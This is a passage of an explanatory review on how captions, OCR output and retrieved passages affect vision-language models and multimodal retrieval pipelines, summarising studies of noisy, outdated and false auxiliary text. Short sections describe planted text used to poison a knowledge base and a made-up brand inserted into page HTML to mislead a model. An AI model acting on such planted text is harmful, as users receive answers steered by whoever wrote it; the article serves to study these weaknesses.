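# How unreliable captions and retrieved text affect multimodal AI systems

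## What is auxiliary text, and how does it enter a multimodal pipeline?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question, put in ordinary language, about an image. The systems that do this today are mostly vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text. Many of them get a third input besides the image and the question: some text that ought to help, such as a caption, lettering that a program has read off the image, a transcript of speech or a passage from an encyclopedia. The general name for this is auxiliary text. Le, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpful Text Hurts*, call the resulting setting tri-modal, and one can write it as

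answer = f(V, Q, C)

where V is the image (or video), Q the question, C the auxiliary text and f the model. The word "tri-modal" is slightly odd, because Q and C are both text. What sets them apart is their origin. The user asks Q, while C comes from somewhere upstream, often from an uncontrolled source, meaning one whose authorship and accuracy the system's operator does not check.

Operators add auxiliary text because an image alone often lacks the information needed to answer people's questions. *CRAG-MM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions that wearers of smart glasses ask, such as what a product costs online or whether a dryer would work in Europe. GPT-5 Mini answered 37.4% of single questions correctly from the image and question alone, and 48.7% when a simple pipeline added image-search records and web pages. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 36.6% to 49.9%, but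 its share of wrong answers also rose, from 25.4% to 27.5%, because it declined fewer questions.

Much of the research uses multiple-choice VQA, in which the model picks from a list of options. One is right and the wrong ones are distractors. The format suits experiments on auxiliary text because a researcher can hold V, Q and the options fixed, change only C, and see whether the answer moves and to which option. (Faithful text, which agrees with the image and bears on the question, raises accuracy.)

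### Where the text comes from

In the table, alt text is the description a web author attaches to an image for people who use screen readers, and OCR (optical character recognition) is software that converts writing in an image into digital text.

| Kind of text | Who writes it | Who could check it | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human caption, alt text | Photographers, editors, web authors, volunteers | Anyone with the image, for what is visible; names and places need someone who knows | Who or what this is, where, on what occasion |
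| Machine caption | A captioning model or a VLM | Anyone with the image | The visible content in words, which a text index or a text-only model can use |
| OCR output | A text-recognition program | Anyone with a sharp enough copy of the image | The exact wording of signs, labels and pages |
| Speech transcript | A speech-recognition program or a typist | Anyone with the soundtrack | What people said, which no frame shows |
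| Metadata | Cameras, uploaders, database editors | Someone with access to the original records | Date, place, maker, identity |
| Retrieved passage | Authors of web pages, encyclopedias, manuals | Someone who researches the subject | Facts about the thing in the picture, such as its price or history |

The third column matters most for what follows. A machine caption or an OCR string restates something in the image, so checking the image again can reveal an error. A passage giving a building's completion date is useful because the photograph does not show the date, but for the same reason, a reader cannot use the photograph to tell whether the date is wrong.

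In practice the rows overlap. In *Hidden in the Metadata*, Edemacu and Shokri (2026) describe knowledge bases of paired images and text, and they count captions, alt text, tags and descriptions as metadata. A caption that a volunteer typed years ago can therefore be retrieved later as a description. They also identify settings where a curator controls the images but others can fill in the text fields, such as product listings and news archives with crowdsourced captions.

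Alt text on the web is often missing or visibly defective. WebAIM, an organisation that audits web accessibility, scanned a million home pages in 2025 and found that 18.5% of images had no alt text. Of the images that did, 13.4% had questionable or repetitive text, such as a file name or the single word "image". According to Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (2026), more than one image in four still falls into one of these groups. These counts probably understate the problem for a VQA pipeline, because they don't include fluent descriptions of the wrong thing.

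### One question through a retrieval pipeline

The most elaborate way to obtain C is multimodal retrieval-augmented generation (multimodal RAG): the system fetches images or text from a knowledge base, a stored collection of entries, and gives them to a model along with the question. *CrossModalQA* (2026) divides the work among a retriever that selects candidate evidence, a reranker that refines the selection, and a generator, the model that writes the answer. *Windsock is Dancing* (2025) has a compact formal version, which in the notation used above comes to

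C = R(V, Q, D), answer = G(V, Q, C)

with D the knowledge base, R the retriever (which returns the k most relevant entries) and G the generator.

Suppose someone wearing camera glasses looks across the East River at a tower in Manhattan and asks who designed it. The question is made up, but the details below come from a real search result that Wang and colleagues print. The later steps borrow from the system in *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG* (Chen, Wongso and colleagues, 2025), which took third place on one task of the competition that used this benchmark. In that system, a small language model first decides whether a question needs outside information, as this question does.

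The first step is to compute an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained network called the encoder assigns to an image or a piece of text so that similar contents get similar lists. CLIP, the encoder that Wang and colleagues use for images, puts pictures and words in the same space, so a photograph of a tower lies near the phrase "a tall tower". The 68,000 images in their knowledge base already have embeddings. When a question arrives, the system computes one for the new photograph, and also for the question if the search uses it.

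Next comes similarity scoring. The usual measure is the dot product: multiply the two lists position by position and add up the results. Where entries have both a picture and a text, Edemacu and Shokri assume a weighted sum,

score = α · (query · image) + (1 − α) · (query · text)

with α between 0 and 1 and each bracket standing for a dot product of embeddings. Take α = 0.5. An entry whose image scores 0.3 and whose text scores 0.8 gets 0.55, and it beats an entry with 0.5 on both. Auxiliary text therefore has an effect before it gets anywhere near the generator, because it helps to decide which entries come back. *Scaling Beyond Context* (2025), a survey of retrieval for documents stored as page images plus OCR text, lists a similar weighted sum and also a looser rule, which admits any page whose image or whose text passes a threshold. Under the looser rule a strong match on the OCR side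 is enough, whatever the page looks like.

Auxiliary text can improve retrieval. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *mRAG*, tested retrievers on InfoSeek, a set of questions whose answers lie in Wikipedia articles. Their best retriever ranked the right article in the top five for 77.8% of the questions when it compared images with images, and for 81.6% when the stored entries also included article text. However, adding machine captions to both the user's image and the stored images lowered the figure to 74.1%.

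The retriever then keeps the k entries with the highest scores. For the tower, Wang and colleagues show a Wikimedia photograph with a similarity of 0.906 and a structured record that lists the building as 8 Spruce Street, with 76 floors, completed in 2010, and Frank Gehry as the architect. The photograph's file name contains "Beekman tower" instead. Both names refer to the same building, but an operator would have to know that to be sure the record matches the picture.

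Other searches go less well. Wang and colleagues left the users' own images out of the knowledge base and, for each one, added as many as thirty similar pictures of something else. The knowledge base covered 93% of the things the questions were about, but searching with the whole photograph found the right one only 52% of the time, and cropping by hand raised that to 58%. Retrieving the record of the wrong tower is therefore an ordinary outcome here. The researchers made the test hard on purpose, and a different collection would give different numbers, but buildings, cars and plants also look alike outside benchmarks.

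Reranking is a second, slower pass over the short list. Chen and colleagues take ten search results, split their text into paragraphs, and have another model score each paragraph against the question on a scale from 0 to 1. They then apply a cutoff:

cutoff = max(0.1, median − 1.5 · MAD)

The median here is that of the ten highest scores, and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of those scores from it. The rule keeps at most three paragraphs. The formula's second term can never exceed the median, so at least half of the ten highest scores always meet it. The rule therefore amounts to keeping the three highest-scoring paragraphs, leaving out any that score below 0.1. Hu and colleagues went further and got their best answers by passing along only one document.

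The system then assembles the prompt. Chen and colleagues join the remaining paragraphs into one block of text, C, with a numbered "Info" tag before each paragraph. The generator receives C in the same prompt as the photograph and the question, which is called joint conditioning, and writes its answer, "Frank Gehry." The tags number the paragraphs but don't show who wrote them, when, or whether anyone checked them. If the search had returned the record of a similar-looking tower, its architect's name would have appeared in the prompt in the same format.

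No step on this route tests whether a statement is true. Embedding scores measure resemblance and reranking scores measure relevance, so a false paragraph about the right building can score well on both. Chen and colleagues add a verification stage, but only after generation.

Unchecked text can enter through web search as well as through the knowledge-base record. In Chen and colleagues' system, a VLM summarizes the photograph, and the system appends that summary to the question to form the web search query. An unchecked machine caption therefore affects which text the search retrieves. Wang and colleagues' web search takes text queries and depends on an image search to name the object in the image. If the image search supplies the wrong name, the retrieved web pages may be accurate but describe something else.

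### The caption pipeline

A simpler design skips retrieval and uses a model's description of the image as C. This design is older than most VLMs in use today, and in its first form the image was not used after it had been described.

In *An Empirical Study of GPT-3 for Few-Shot Knowledge-Based VQA*, Yang, Gan and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3, a language model that could not take images, to answer questions about pictures. They ran each picture through a captioning model and built a text prompt from an instruction, up to sixteen solved examples, the caption and the question. In their illustration, the caption mentions people with umbrellas in a snowy parking lot, the question is about the warmest temperature at which such weather can occur, and GPT-3 completes the text with "32 degrees". This design is answer = f(Q, C), where Q is the question and C is the caption, so GPT-3 receives only the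 information from the image V that the caption preserves.

On OK-VQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge, the method scored 46.9% with a machine caption, while the best purpose-trained system at the time scored 39.4%. The method scored 30.1% with an empty string in place of the caption. It scored 48.7% with one human caption and 53.3% with five together, which suggests that omissions in the machine captions hurt accuracy more than errors did.

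Omissions in captions matter more when the questions are about visual detail. For VQAv2, a test of this kind, Yang and colleagues cite human scores of 40.8% with the question alone, 57.5% with the question and captions, and 83.3% with the image. In one of their failure cases, the caption describes a man flying through the air on a snowboard but doesn't mention the colour of his jacket. When asked for the colour, GPT-3 answered "black", but the jacket was red.

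*PromptCap* (2022) moved the question ahead of the captioning step. Its captioning model writes a description to suit the question, so a question about a jacket is more likely to get a caption that mentions the jacket.

Current products still describe images in words, though mainly to make them searchable. In Microsoft's *Tutorial* for Azure AI Search, software extracts the images from PDF files, a generative model writes a short description of each, and the search index stores embeddings of the descriptions alongside those of the document text. Microsoft also documents a second method that embeds the images directly, without descriptions. In the first method, the model describes each image before anyone has asked a question, so it cannot tailor the description to the question as PromptCap does, and a mistake stays in the index until someone rebuilds the entry.

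### Five ways the text can be bad

The tower can serve once more, with invented faults.

An irrelevant passage may be accurate, but it has no bearing on the question. For example, a paragraph about ferry traffic on the East River does not help answer a question about the architect.

Mistaken text describes the right subject but contains unintentional errors. For example, a typist might enter 67 floors instead of 76, or a captioning model might describe one tower as two.

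Outdated text was once correct but no longer is. For example, the record for 8 Spruce Street names an owner and a management company, and either can change without the record being updated. The web search that Chen and colleagues used returns the date each page was last updated, which a pipeline can use to judge whether the text may be outdated. Captions and alt text usually have no such date.

Text attached to the wrong image is hard to catch because every statement in it may be true. If a photograph of one tower is paired with the record of the neighbouring tower, a fact-checker who sees only the record would approve it. Only someone who can identify the building in the photograph would find the error.

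Planted text is deliberately false. Someone edits a description or uploads an entry so that the retriever will pick it up and the answer will change, a practice known as poisoning. A planted entry may read just like an honest mistake, but its author words it to match questions people are likely to ask, while an honest mistake turns up in a search by accident.

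## How do ordinary errors in captions and retrieved text reach the answer?

Most bad auxiliary text is accidental. For example, a search may return captions of the wrong scene, or an OCR program may lose part of a page. The effects are easiest to follow in retrieval-augmented captioning, where a model describes a photograph using captions that people wrote for similar photographs. Because the model has no question to answer, researchers can often trace a wrong word in its output to the caption that supplied it.

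### Copying from captions of similar images

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Retrieval Robustness for Retrieval-Augmented Image Captioning*, studied SmallCap, a small captioning model from 2023. SmallCap uses CLIP to find the four stored captions that best match a photograph and puts them in a prompt after the words "Similar images show". A language model receives this prompt and the encoded image, and completes the sentence "This image shows ...". For one photograph, three of the four retrieved captions contained the word "elephant". SmallCap also wrote "elephant", which made its caption wrong for the photograph. The retrieved captions were presumably true of the pictures people wrote them for.

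Li and colleagues tested SmallCap, a model that uses retrieved captions to help it describe an image, on COCO, a standard collection of photographs with human captions. They used CIDEr, a score that rates a machine caption by its overlap with the human ones and gives more weight to distinctive words. SmallCap scored 120.1 with the four best-matching captions and 70.1 with four captions retrieved for some other image, well below a baseline with no retrieved captions. With the four lowest-ranked of the top seven captions, it scored 117.1, still above the baseline. Shuffling or reversing the captions had almost no effect.

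Li and colleagues suspected that repetition was the cause. They looked at words that occur in more than half of the retrieved captions, leaving out common ones like "of" and "the", and ran a test with three captions at a time. When two captions suited the photograph and one came from a random image, the repeated words appeared in the output 86.47% of the time. When two came from the random image and only one suited the photograph, they appeared 20.84% of the time. If SmallCap had simply copied the majority's words, the two figures would have been about equal, so the image (or the one good caption) clearly has some influence, though in about one case in five it didn't keep the irrelevant words out. A separate analysis estimated how much each input word contributed to each output word, and the repeated words contributed more than the rest even when both captions containing them were irrelevant.

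The likely cause is the training data. With four retrieved captions, repeated words also appeared in the human captions for 99.2% of the training examples, so copying them was nearly always right. For validation images, which SmallCap had not trained on, this fell to 91.0%, but its captions contained the repeated words 96.7% of the time. In at least 5.7% of cases, it therefore seems to have copied a word that no annotator used, though some of those words may have been correct.

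Repetition can't be the only explanation, because four captions taken at random rarely share a distinctive word, yet they still lower the model's score by 50 points. Li and colleagues think the model had come to depend on repeated words and did badly without them.

Their remedy was to vary the captions during training, an idea related to training question-answering models on irrelevant passages. They drew captions at random from the top seven matches instead of always using the best ones. For a version of SmallCap that uses one caption, this raised the score with random captions from 73.2 to 98.9. With the usual four captions, that score rose only from 70.1 to 73.1, and the score with well-matched captions slipped from 120.1 to 119.2. The model still copied repeated words 96.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as before. That may be because any four of the top seven captions still tend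 to agree with one another, so the training continues to reward copying. The score on photographs of objects outside COCO's range rose modestly, from 68.3 to 71.1.

SmallCap is an older captioner whose language models, GPT-2 and a 350-million-parameter version of OPT, are tiny by current standards. Li and colleagues tested no other captioner, so SmallCap's error rates shouldn't be used to estimate those of current VLMs. The mechanism is more likely to carry over, because training on helpful text rewards any model for relying on it.

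Later work on the same design points to heavy reliance on the retrieved text. Fonseca, Martins and Rocha (2025), in *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction*, built a captioner that also puts four retrieved captions into a GPT-2 prompt. On COCO, the full model scored 103.4, a version that used the image only to look up captions scored 101.6, and a version that had the image's embedding but no captions scored 76.6. So once the captions were in the prompt, adding the image's embedding raised the score by less than two points. They didn't try random captions, but a model built this way would have little else to rely on if the search failed. The order of the captions again barely mattered. Choosing the captions for variety, from the sixteen nearest, lowered the score to 90.3, and choosing ones that resembled each other lowered it to 93.5.

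A different remedy is to trim the retrieved sentences. *RORPCap* (2025) keeps only the words for objects and the relations between them, on the grounds that adjectives, adverbs and position words interfere with the new caption. This would remove some noise, but it would keep "elephant" because that is an object word.

### Captions that misdirect the search

Machine captions can also do harm earlier, during the search, as in the drop Hu and colleagues found on InfoSeek when they captioned both sides. They generated the captions with a small VLM, Qwen2-VL-2B, and also tested other combinations on InfoSeek and on Encyclopedic-VQA, whose questions are largely about particular species and landmarks. The table gives Recall@1, the percentage of questions for which the right article ranked first.

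| User's side of the search | Stored entry | InfoSeek | Encyclopedic-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Image | 57.70 | 54.50 |
| Image and caption | Image | 56.12 | 53.26 |
| Image | Image and article text | 63.42 | 61.85 |
| Image and caption | Image and article text | 64.44 | 62.61 |
| Image and caption | Image and caption | 53.02 | 49.26 |
| Caption | Caption | 17.77 | 12.61 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that a caption on the user's side improves Recall@1 by about one point, but the table shows this gain only when the stored entries include article text. When the entries are images alone, the same captions make the search slightly worse.

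Matching captions to captions works very badly, which Hu and colleagues attribute to discrepancies between the two captions. One caption might describe a church's doorway and the other the same church's spire, so the captions are less alike than the photographs. Captions also tend to be generic. "A tall stone tower with a clock" may be accurate and still fit hundreds of articles, so even a caption without errors can lead the search to the wrong one.

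Reranking can also move the right article out of first place after the system has retrieved it. On InfoSeek, the right article ranked first for 64.44% of questions before reranking. When Hu and colleagues had Qwen2-VL-7B compare the top five candidates two at a time, the figure fell to 51.84%. When the same model ordered all five at once, the figure was 65.88%, slightly above the starting point. A reranker that compared embeddings reduced the figure to 33.18%, about half what it was before reranking.

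The ranking matters even more because Hu and colleagues got their best answers with a single article. On Encyclopedic-VQA, using five articles instead of one raised the chance that the prompt included the right article from 66.42% to 80.8%. But the share of answers judged correct fell by 2.11 percentage points with GPT-4.1 as the judge and by 0.17 points with InternVL3. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the model's bias toward content early in the prompt and to interference from the irrelevant articles.

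They had more success with a loop in which the model reads one article at a time, drafts an answer, checks it against the article and moves to the next article if the check fails. With Qwen2-VL-7B, this raised accuracy on Encyclopedic-VQA from 41.77% to 45.66% when GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and from 17.65% to 19.49% when InternVL3 graded them. Accuracy rose under both graders, but the GPT-4.1 figures are more than twice the InternVL3 figures, so the absolute values deserve little weight.

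### Irrelevant evidence beside the correct evidence

*MRAG-Suite* (Ji, 2025) tested whether irrelevant material confuses models, using eight sets of questions about charts, photographs, slides and scanned pages. Each model answered with only the correct evidence, with the correct evidence plus irrelevant items that CLIP rated as similar, and with the irrelevant items alone. The table shows the percentage of correct short answers for two of the six models, both of which are now old.

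| Questions about | Model | Correct only | Correct plus irrelevant | Irrelevant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned manuals and forms | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 31.3 | 29.1 | 1.2 |
| | Claude 3.5 | 25.9 | 26.6 | 2.4 |
| Technical plots | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 41.4 | 33.8 | 5.9 |
| | Claude 3.5 | 29.3 | 25.7 | 12.7 |
| Animals and objects in photographs | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 29.8 | 29.6 | 30.9 |
| | Claude 3.5 | 29.7 | 24.1 | 26.9 |
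| Open-web images and text | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 15.4 | 15.8 | 17.2 |
| | Claude 3.5 | 16.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |

Ji describes a steady decline from the first condition to the third, but the scores are much less regular. Across all six models and eight question sets, adding irrelevant items lowered the score in 28 of 48 comparisons and raised it in the other 20. In 11 of the 48, the model scored higher with irrelevant evidence alone than with correct evidence alone. In one of these, Pixtral scored 25.6% on the open-web questions with irrelevant evidence and 0.9% with correct evidence, which looks more like a fault in the run than a property of the model.

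The near-zero scores on scanned manuals are expected, because a model can't know what a form contains without seeing it. They show that missing the right page in a search lowers scores greatly and consistently. Adding irrelevant items to the right page usually does little harm in these results, but there are exceptions. Phi-4, a smaller model, fell from 32.1% to 6.7% on the plots when irrelevant items accompanied the correct ones.

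A short answer can be right while the explanation around it is invented, so Ji also built a program to check longer answers claim by claim. It works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into the smallest statements that one could verify separately.
2. A model compares each statement with each of up to three retrieved images and three retrieved passages, and decides whether the item supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither.
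3. The program labels the statement "supported" if any item supports it. Failing that, the label is "contradicted" if any item contradicts it, and "neutral" otherwise.

Ji calls the share of neutral statements the hallucination rate. In one example, the model correctly reported that a dog was catching a frisbee but made up the frisbee's colour and the dog's breed. The checker flagged only the invented details. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B on the scanned manuals and forms, the hallucination rate was 24.4% with correct evidence, 28.1% with irrelevant items added and 57.9% with irrelevant items alone. On the plots, however, Claude 3.5 had a higher rate with correct evidence (75.2%) than with irrelevant evidence (55.1%).

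There are two reasons to be careful with the checker. One of its other measures counts supported statements that no retrieved item supports. The labelling rule should make this measure zero, yet Ji reports values above 50%. The rule for combining judgments matters more for unreliable text, because a single supporting item outweighs any number of contradicting ones. If one retrieved passage names the wrong architect for a building and the model repeats the name, the checker, which measures only agreement with the retrieved evidence, marks the claim as supported.

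### Text that OCR has changed

Such errors arise whenever optical character recognition (OCR) turns page images into text for search. *Lost in OCR Translation?* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which OCR noise made retrieval less accurate and misread characters made answers less accurate. OCR can also change a document's meaning even when it reads every character correctly.

*When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a contract that requires delivery within 60 days and sets a penalty of $2,000 a day. The figures from an earlier draft, 90 days and $5,000, were struck out but still visible on the page. The OCR program transcribed all the words but dropped the strikethroughs, so the text read "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and "$5,000 $2,000 per day". The language model that received this text could not determine which terms applied and attributed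 the conflict to "drafting errors" in the contract. Unlike speech recognizers, which sometimes invent sentences that nobody spoke, the OCR program had added nothing to the text.

Sun and colleagues tested ten OCR systems on 570 business documents chosen for their difficulty, including very long receipts, tables that run over several pages, and old books with vertical text. Every system's output went through the same retrieval pipeline, and GPT-5 wrote the answers. The OCR score was a poor guide to answer accuracy. Pages with watermarks had an average OCR score of 80.5% and an answer accuracy of 90.2%, because a reader can guess a few garbled characters from the words around them. Pages where underlining, colour or strikethrough carries meaning had a higher OCR score, 82.9%, but an answer accuracy of only about 53%. The researchers wrote the questions for those pages by hand to refer to the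 formatting, so the test design accounts for some of this gap.

They then compared one system's text with a perfect transcription to find the stage at which errors cause wrong answers. On very wide pages, such as project charts, the share of needed evidence that the search retrieved and the accuracy of the answers both fell by about 22 points, because the search missed the relevant passages. On pages with meaningful formatting, retrieval fell by only 10.6 points but accuracy fell by 41.2. The search mostly found the right passage, but the passage no longer contained what the question asked about.

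Across the document types, GPT-5 answered an average of 73.54% of the questions correctly from OCR text and 89.76% from perfect text. Sun and colleagues report 100% accuracy with perfect text elsewhere in the paper, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap's pattern across document types changed little when they used a different retriever or divided the text differently.

Sun and colleagues tested whether showing the model the page itself would avoid the problem. They kept the text search but gave GPT-5 images of the retrieved pages instead of their text. Overall accuracy fell from 73.54% to 52.92%. It improved mainly on pages with meaningful formatting, from 40.32% to 51.58%. In this set-up, at least, flawed text was a better basis for most answers than page images. The researchers don't report a version in which GPT-5 received both.

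Another option is to have a language model repair the text. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs in Question Answering on Multilingual Noisy OCR Data* (2025) compares correcting the OCR text before the question-answering step with correcting the answers afterwards. Correcting the text first gave more accurate answers, probably because a finished answer offers too little context to work out which word was on the page. Cleaning the collections of libraries and archives this way would be enormously expensive, according to the same study. Correction also wouldn't help with the contract, because every word in the transcription is spelled correctly and nothing in it records which figures someone had crossed out.

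## Do models believe a false text over the image?

In the contract example, the OCR text had lost something that only the page image still showed. In other cases, the image plainly shows the answer, but a fluent text beside it gives a different one. Whether the model answers correctly then depends on how it weighs the two inputs.

*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLMs on such conflicts, using 5,500 questions about everyday photographs (from VQAv2), scanned documents, mathematical figures and screenshots of web pages. For the first three sets, GPT-4o wrote two short descriptions of each image: a matched text that leads to the right answer even without the image, and a corrupted text that leads to a wrong one. For a question about which green vegetable is on a pizza, the matched text mentioned slices of green pepper and the corrupted text mentioned broccoli florets.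 A third text was an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Every prompt introduced the text with a warning that it might contain errors.

Each model answered from the image alone, from the text alone, and from both together. Deng and colleagues kept only the questions for which the first two answers differed, and calculated

text preference ratio = p_text / (p_text + p_image)

where p_text is the share of these questions on which the answer from both inputs repeats the text-only answer, and p_image is the share on which it repeats the image-only answer. Suppose 100 questions remain, and the joint answer repeats the text-only answer 60 times, the image-only answer 20 times and neither 20 times. The ratio is 60/80, or 75%. A simpler measure is the text-following rate, the share of cases in which the answer adopts the claim made by a false text. For these 100 questions it would be 60%.

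The table shows the results for everyday photographs, in percent. Deng and colleagues don't give version numbers for the two Claude models, but they cite the documentation for Claude 3.

| Model | Accuracy, image only | Accuracy with corrupted text | Text preference ratio, corrupted | Text preference ratio, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 | 49.9 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 | 69.0 |
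| GPT-4o mini | 69.8 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 89.2 |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1 | 25.5 | 82.7 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 13.2 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3 | 49.3 | 59.4 | 88.3 |
| Phi3.5 | 75.7 | 35.2 | 74.1 | 79.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0 | 42.9 | 67.6 | 79.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 81.0 | 37.6 | 74.4 | 86.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 | 86.3 |

Deng and colleagues call the pattern "blind faith in text". The phrase fits LLaVA-NeXT-7B, whose ratio was almost the same whether the text was true or false. It fits GPT-4o less well, because its ratio was 69% with matched text and 27% with corrupted text, so it had some ability to tell them apart. A high ratio is mostly a good sign with matched text, because when the image-only answer differs from the text, the image-only answer is usually wrong. The comparison between matched and corrupted text is rough, since a model disagrees with matched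 text mainly when it has misread the image, and it may have been unsure of that reading anyway.

A weakness of the ratio is that it leaves out answers that match neither the image-only nor the text-only answer. Qwen2-VL-7B must have given many such answers, because it lost 35 points of accuracy to corrupted text although its ratio was only 29%.

### What makes a model lean on the text

The ratio varied with the kind of question. With corrupted text, Claude Sonnet's ratio was 3.2% on scanned documents and 29.1% on mathematical figures, and GPT-4o's was 18.0% and 49.0%. Deng and colleagues offer a plausible explanation based on how certain a model was of its image-only and text-only answers, which they estimated from the probabilities it gave to the words in them. When certainty was high for the text and low for the image, the model's answer from both together tended to follow the text. In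 the opposite case, it tended to follow the image. When both were low, the model often gave a third answer. Both Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o were least accurate from the image alone on mathematical figures.

On the web pages, the models had to name the brand shown in a screenshot, with the page's HTML as the accompanying text. The researchers corrupted the HTML by inserting a made-up brand, as someone running a fraudulent site might do to evade detection. Molmo-7B-D fell from 87.4% to 41.4%, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet did not fall. In the example Deng and colleagues print, however, the HTML still contains the real brand's name after the false one, so the text contradicts itself as well as the screenshot. That probably made the falsehood easier to reject.

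Irrelevant passages had little effect, and on the everyday photographs they never lowered a model's score by more than about three points. Deng and colleagues also used keyword search to find passages that shared words with the question but had nothing to do with the image. The text preference ratio rose as the passages matched the question more closely, but for Molmo-7B-D it only reached somewhat over 10%, compared with 9.4% for random passages.

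Among the three LLaVA-NeXT models, the larger ones followed corrupted text less often. The ratio with corrupted text fell from 85.5% at 7 billion parameters to 67.6% at 34 billion. But the gap between matched and corrupted text was about 12 points for both the 13B and 34B models, so the 34B model followed text less often without getting better at telling true text from false.

Deng and colleagues trace the bias to training data. VLMs start from language models, which have seen far more text than image-and-text pairs. Suppose a model trains on N text-only examples and M examples with images. Their theorem sets upper limits on its expected error, roughly

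error with images ≤ a_image + N/(N + M) · d + s

error on text alone ≤ a_text + M/(N + M) · d + s

Each a is the lowest error that the model's design allows on that kind of data, d is the largest possible difference between its errors on the two kinds, and s shrinks as the total amount of data grows. With nine text-only examples for every one with an image, d has a weight of 0.9 in the first limit and 0.1 in the second. The model may therefore be less reliable with images, which could lead it to rely more on text.

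This is suggestive at best. The limits are upper bounds, and a high upper bound doesn't show that the error itself is high. The theorem also assumes one round of training on mixed data and doesn't cover inputs whose image and text disagree, so it doesn't show that a model that does worse with images will follow the text. In the researchers' fine-tuning experiments, a model trained without text-only examples tended to reject text indiscriminately. That gives some support to the idea that the mix of data matters, but it doesn't show that the imbalance in pretraining caused the original bias.

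### Models that report the image instead

In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (July 2025), Hua, Yun and Pavlick found that VLMs built on language models don't all lean toward text, which suggests that the imbalance isn't the only cause. They paired photographs with one-line captions naming something else, such as a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked the model either what was in the image or what the caption said. The model chose from five options, which always included both the pictured object and the one named in the caption.

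The study tested four models with 7 billion parameters each: LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when the question was about the caption than when it was about the image, even though repeating a caption requires no vision. Most wrong answers in the study named the content of the other source, so these two models were mainly describing the image when asked about the caption.

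Qwen2.5-VL was more balanced, but not on every dataset. When asked about the image, it was right 91.7% of the time on Pascal VOC, a set of ordinary photographs, but only 34.5% on CIFAR-10 and 31.4% on CIFAR-100. When asked about the caption on the two CIFAR sets, it was right 98% of the time. CIFAR pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, so the model may have followed the caption because the image was weak evidence, as Deng and colleagues' results on certainty would suggest. Hua and colleagues instead look for the cause inside the model.

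Their first hypothesis was that the model loses track of which information came from the image and which from the caption. To test this, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from the model's internal activations. After the early layers, one probe could identify the object in the image and another the object in the caption, both with very high accuracy, whichever one the question was about. Their second hypothesis was that the model fails to detect the conflict. But a probe for whether the image and caption agreed was almost perfectly accurate in the last layers. It also mostly worked on object classes it had not been trained on, with a small drop in accuracy toward the end of the network. The activations therefore contained both facts and some information about the conflict, but the probes can't show whether the model uses this information.

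In the third test, Hua and colleagues checked which source dominates. They sorted the activations into as many clusters as there were object classes, then measured whether the clusters matched the images or the captions. On Pascal VOC, the clusters in Qwen2.5-VL matched whichever source the question asked about. On CIFAR-100, they matched the caption even when the question was about the image. Across all models, datasets and questions, accuracy rose with how much better the last layer's clusters matched the requested source than the other one (r = 0.94). Part of this correlation is expected, because the model produces its answer from the last layer's activations, so two inputs that both lead to the answer "cat" should have similar activations there.

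Hua and colleagues provide stronger evidence by changing the model. Attention heads are small components that move information between positions in the prompt, and they multiplied the output of individual heads in Qwen2.5-VL by ten. The table shows how this affected accuracy, in percent.

| Amplified head | CIFAR-10, asked about the image | Pascal VOC, asked about the image | Pascal VOC, asked about the caption |
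|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 91.7 | 86.0 |
| "Router" head | 44.5 | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| "Image promotion" head | 47.5 | 96.3 | 55.0 |
| "Caption promotion" head | 24.8 | 73.5 | 96.3 |

The router head strengthens the source that the question asks about. Each promotion head strengthens the same source regardless of the question, so it improves performance on one task and reduces it on the other. Hua and colleagues found these heads using Pascal VOC, and the effects mostly carried over to the other datasets. None of the three heads raised accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images to 50%.

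The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Deng and colleagues asked only about the image, so their test could not show whether a model fails to report what a text says. When Hua and colleagues asked about the image, they also found models that followed the false caption, namely LLaVA-1.5 on two datasets and Qwen2.5-VL on the CIFAR datasets. The materials also differed. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o write corrupted texts that were meant to be coherent and to answer the question, while Hua and colleagues picked a wrong class at random, which can pair a picture of a car with the caption "an image of a horse". The studies tested no models in common, though both included members of the LLaVA and Qwen families. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the model and the task. False text is the main danger for a pipeline that asks about the image, but a pipeline that asks what a product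 description states may get an answer about the product photograph.

### The order of image and text

The order of the image and text in the prompt also matters. When Deng and colleagues put the text before the image for one model, Phi3.5, its text preference ratio rose with all three kinds of text. They suggest that whichever input comes first may have extra influence.

In September 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues found the opposite in *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*. Their prompts began with an instruction to answer from the image and ended with the question. Between these, they changed only the order of the image and its description. The false descriptions changed the one detail the question asked about, such as the colour of a cup. The model chose between the answer in the image and the answer in the text. The table shows the percentage of cases in which it chose the image's answer.

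| Photographs from | Model | Image only | Image, then false text | False text, then image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.5 | 28.3 | 45.0 |
| | Idefics3-8B | 89.6 | 41.0 | 67.7 |
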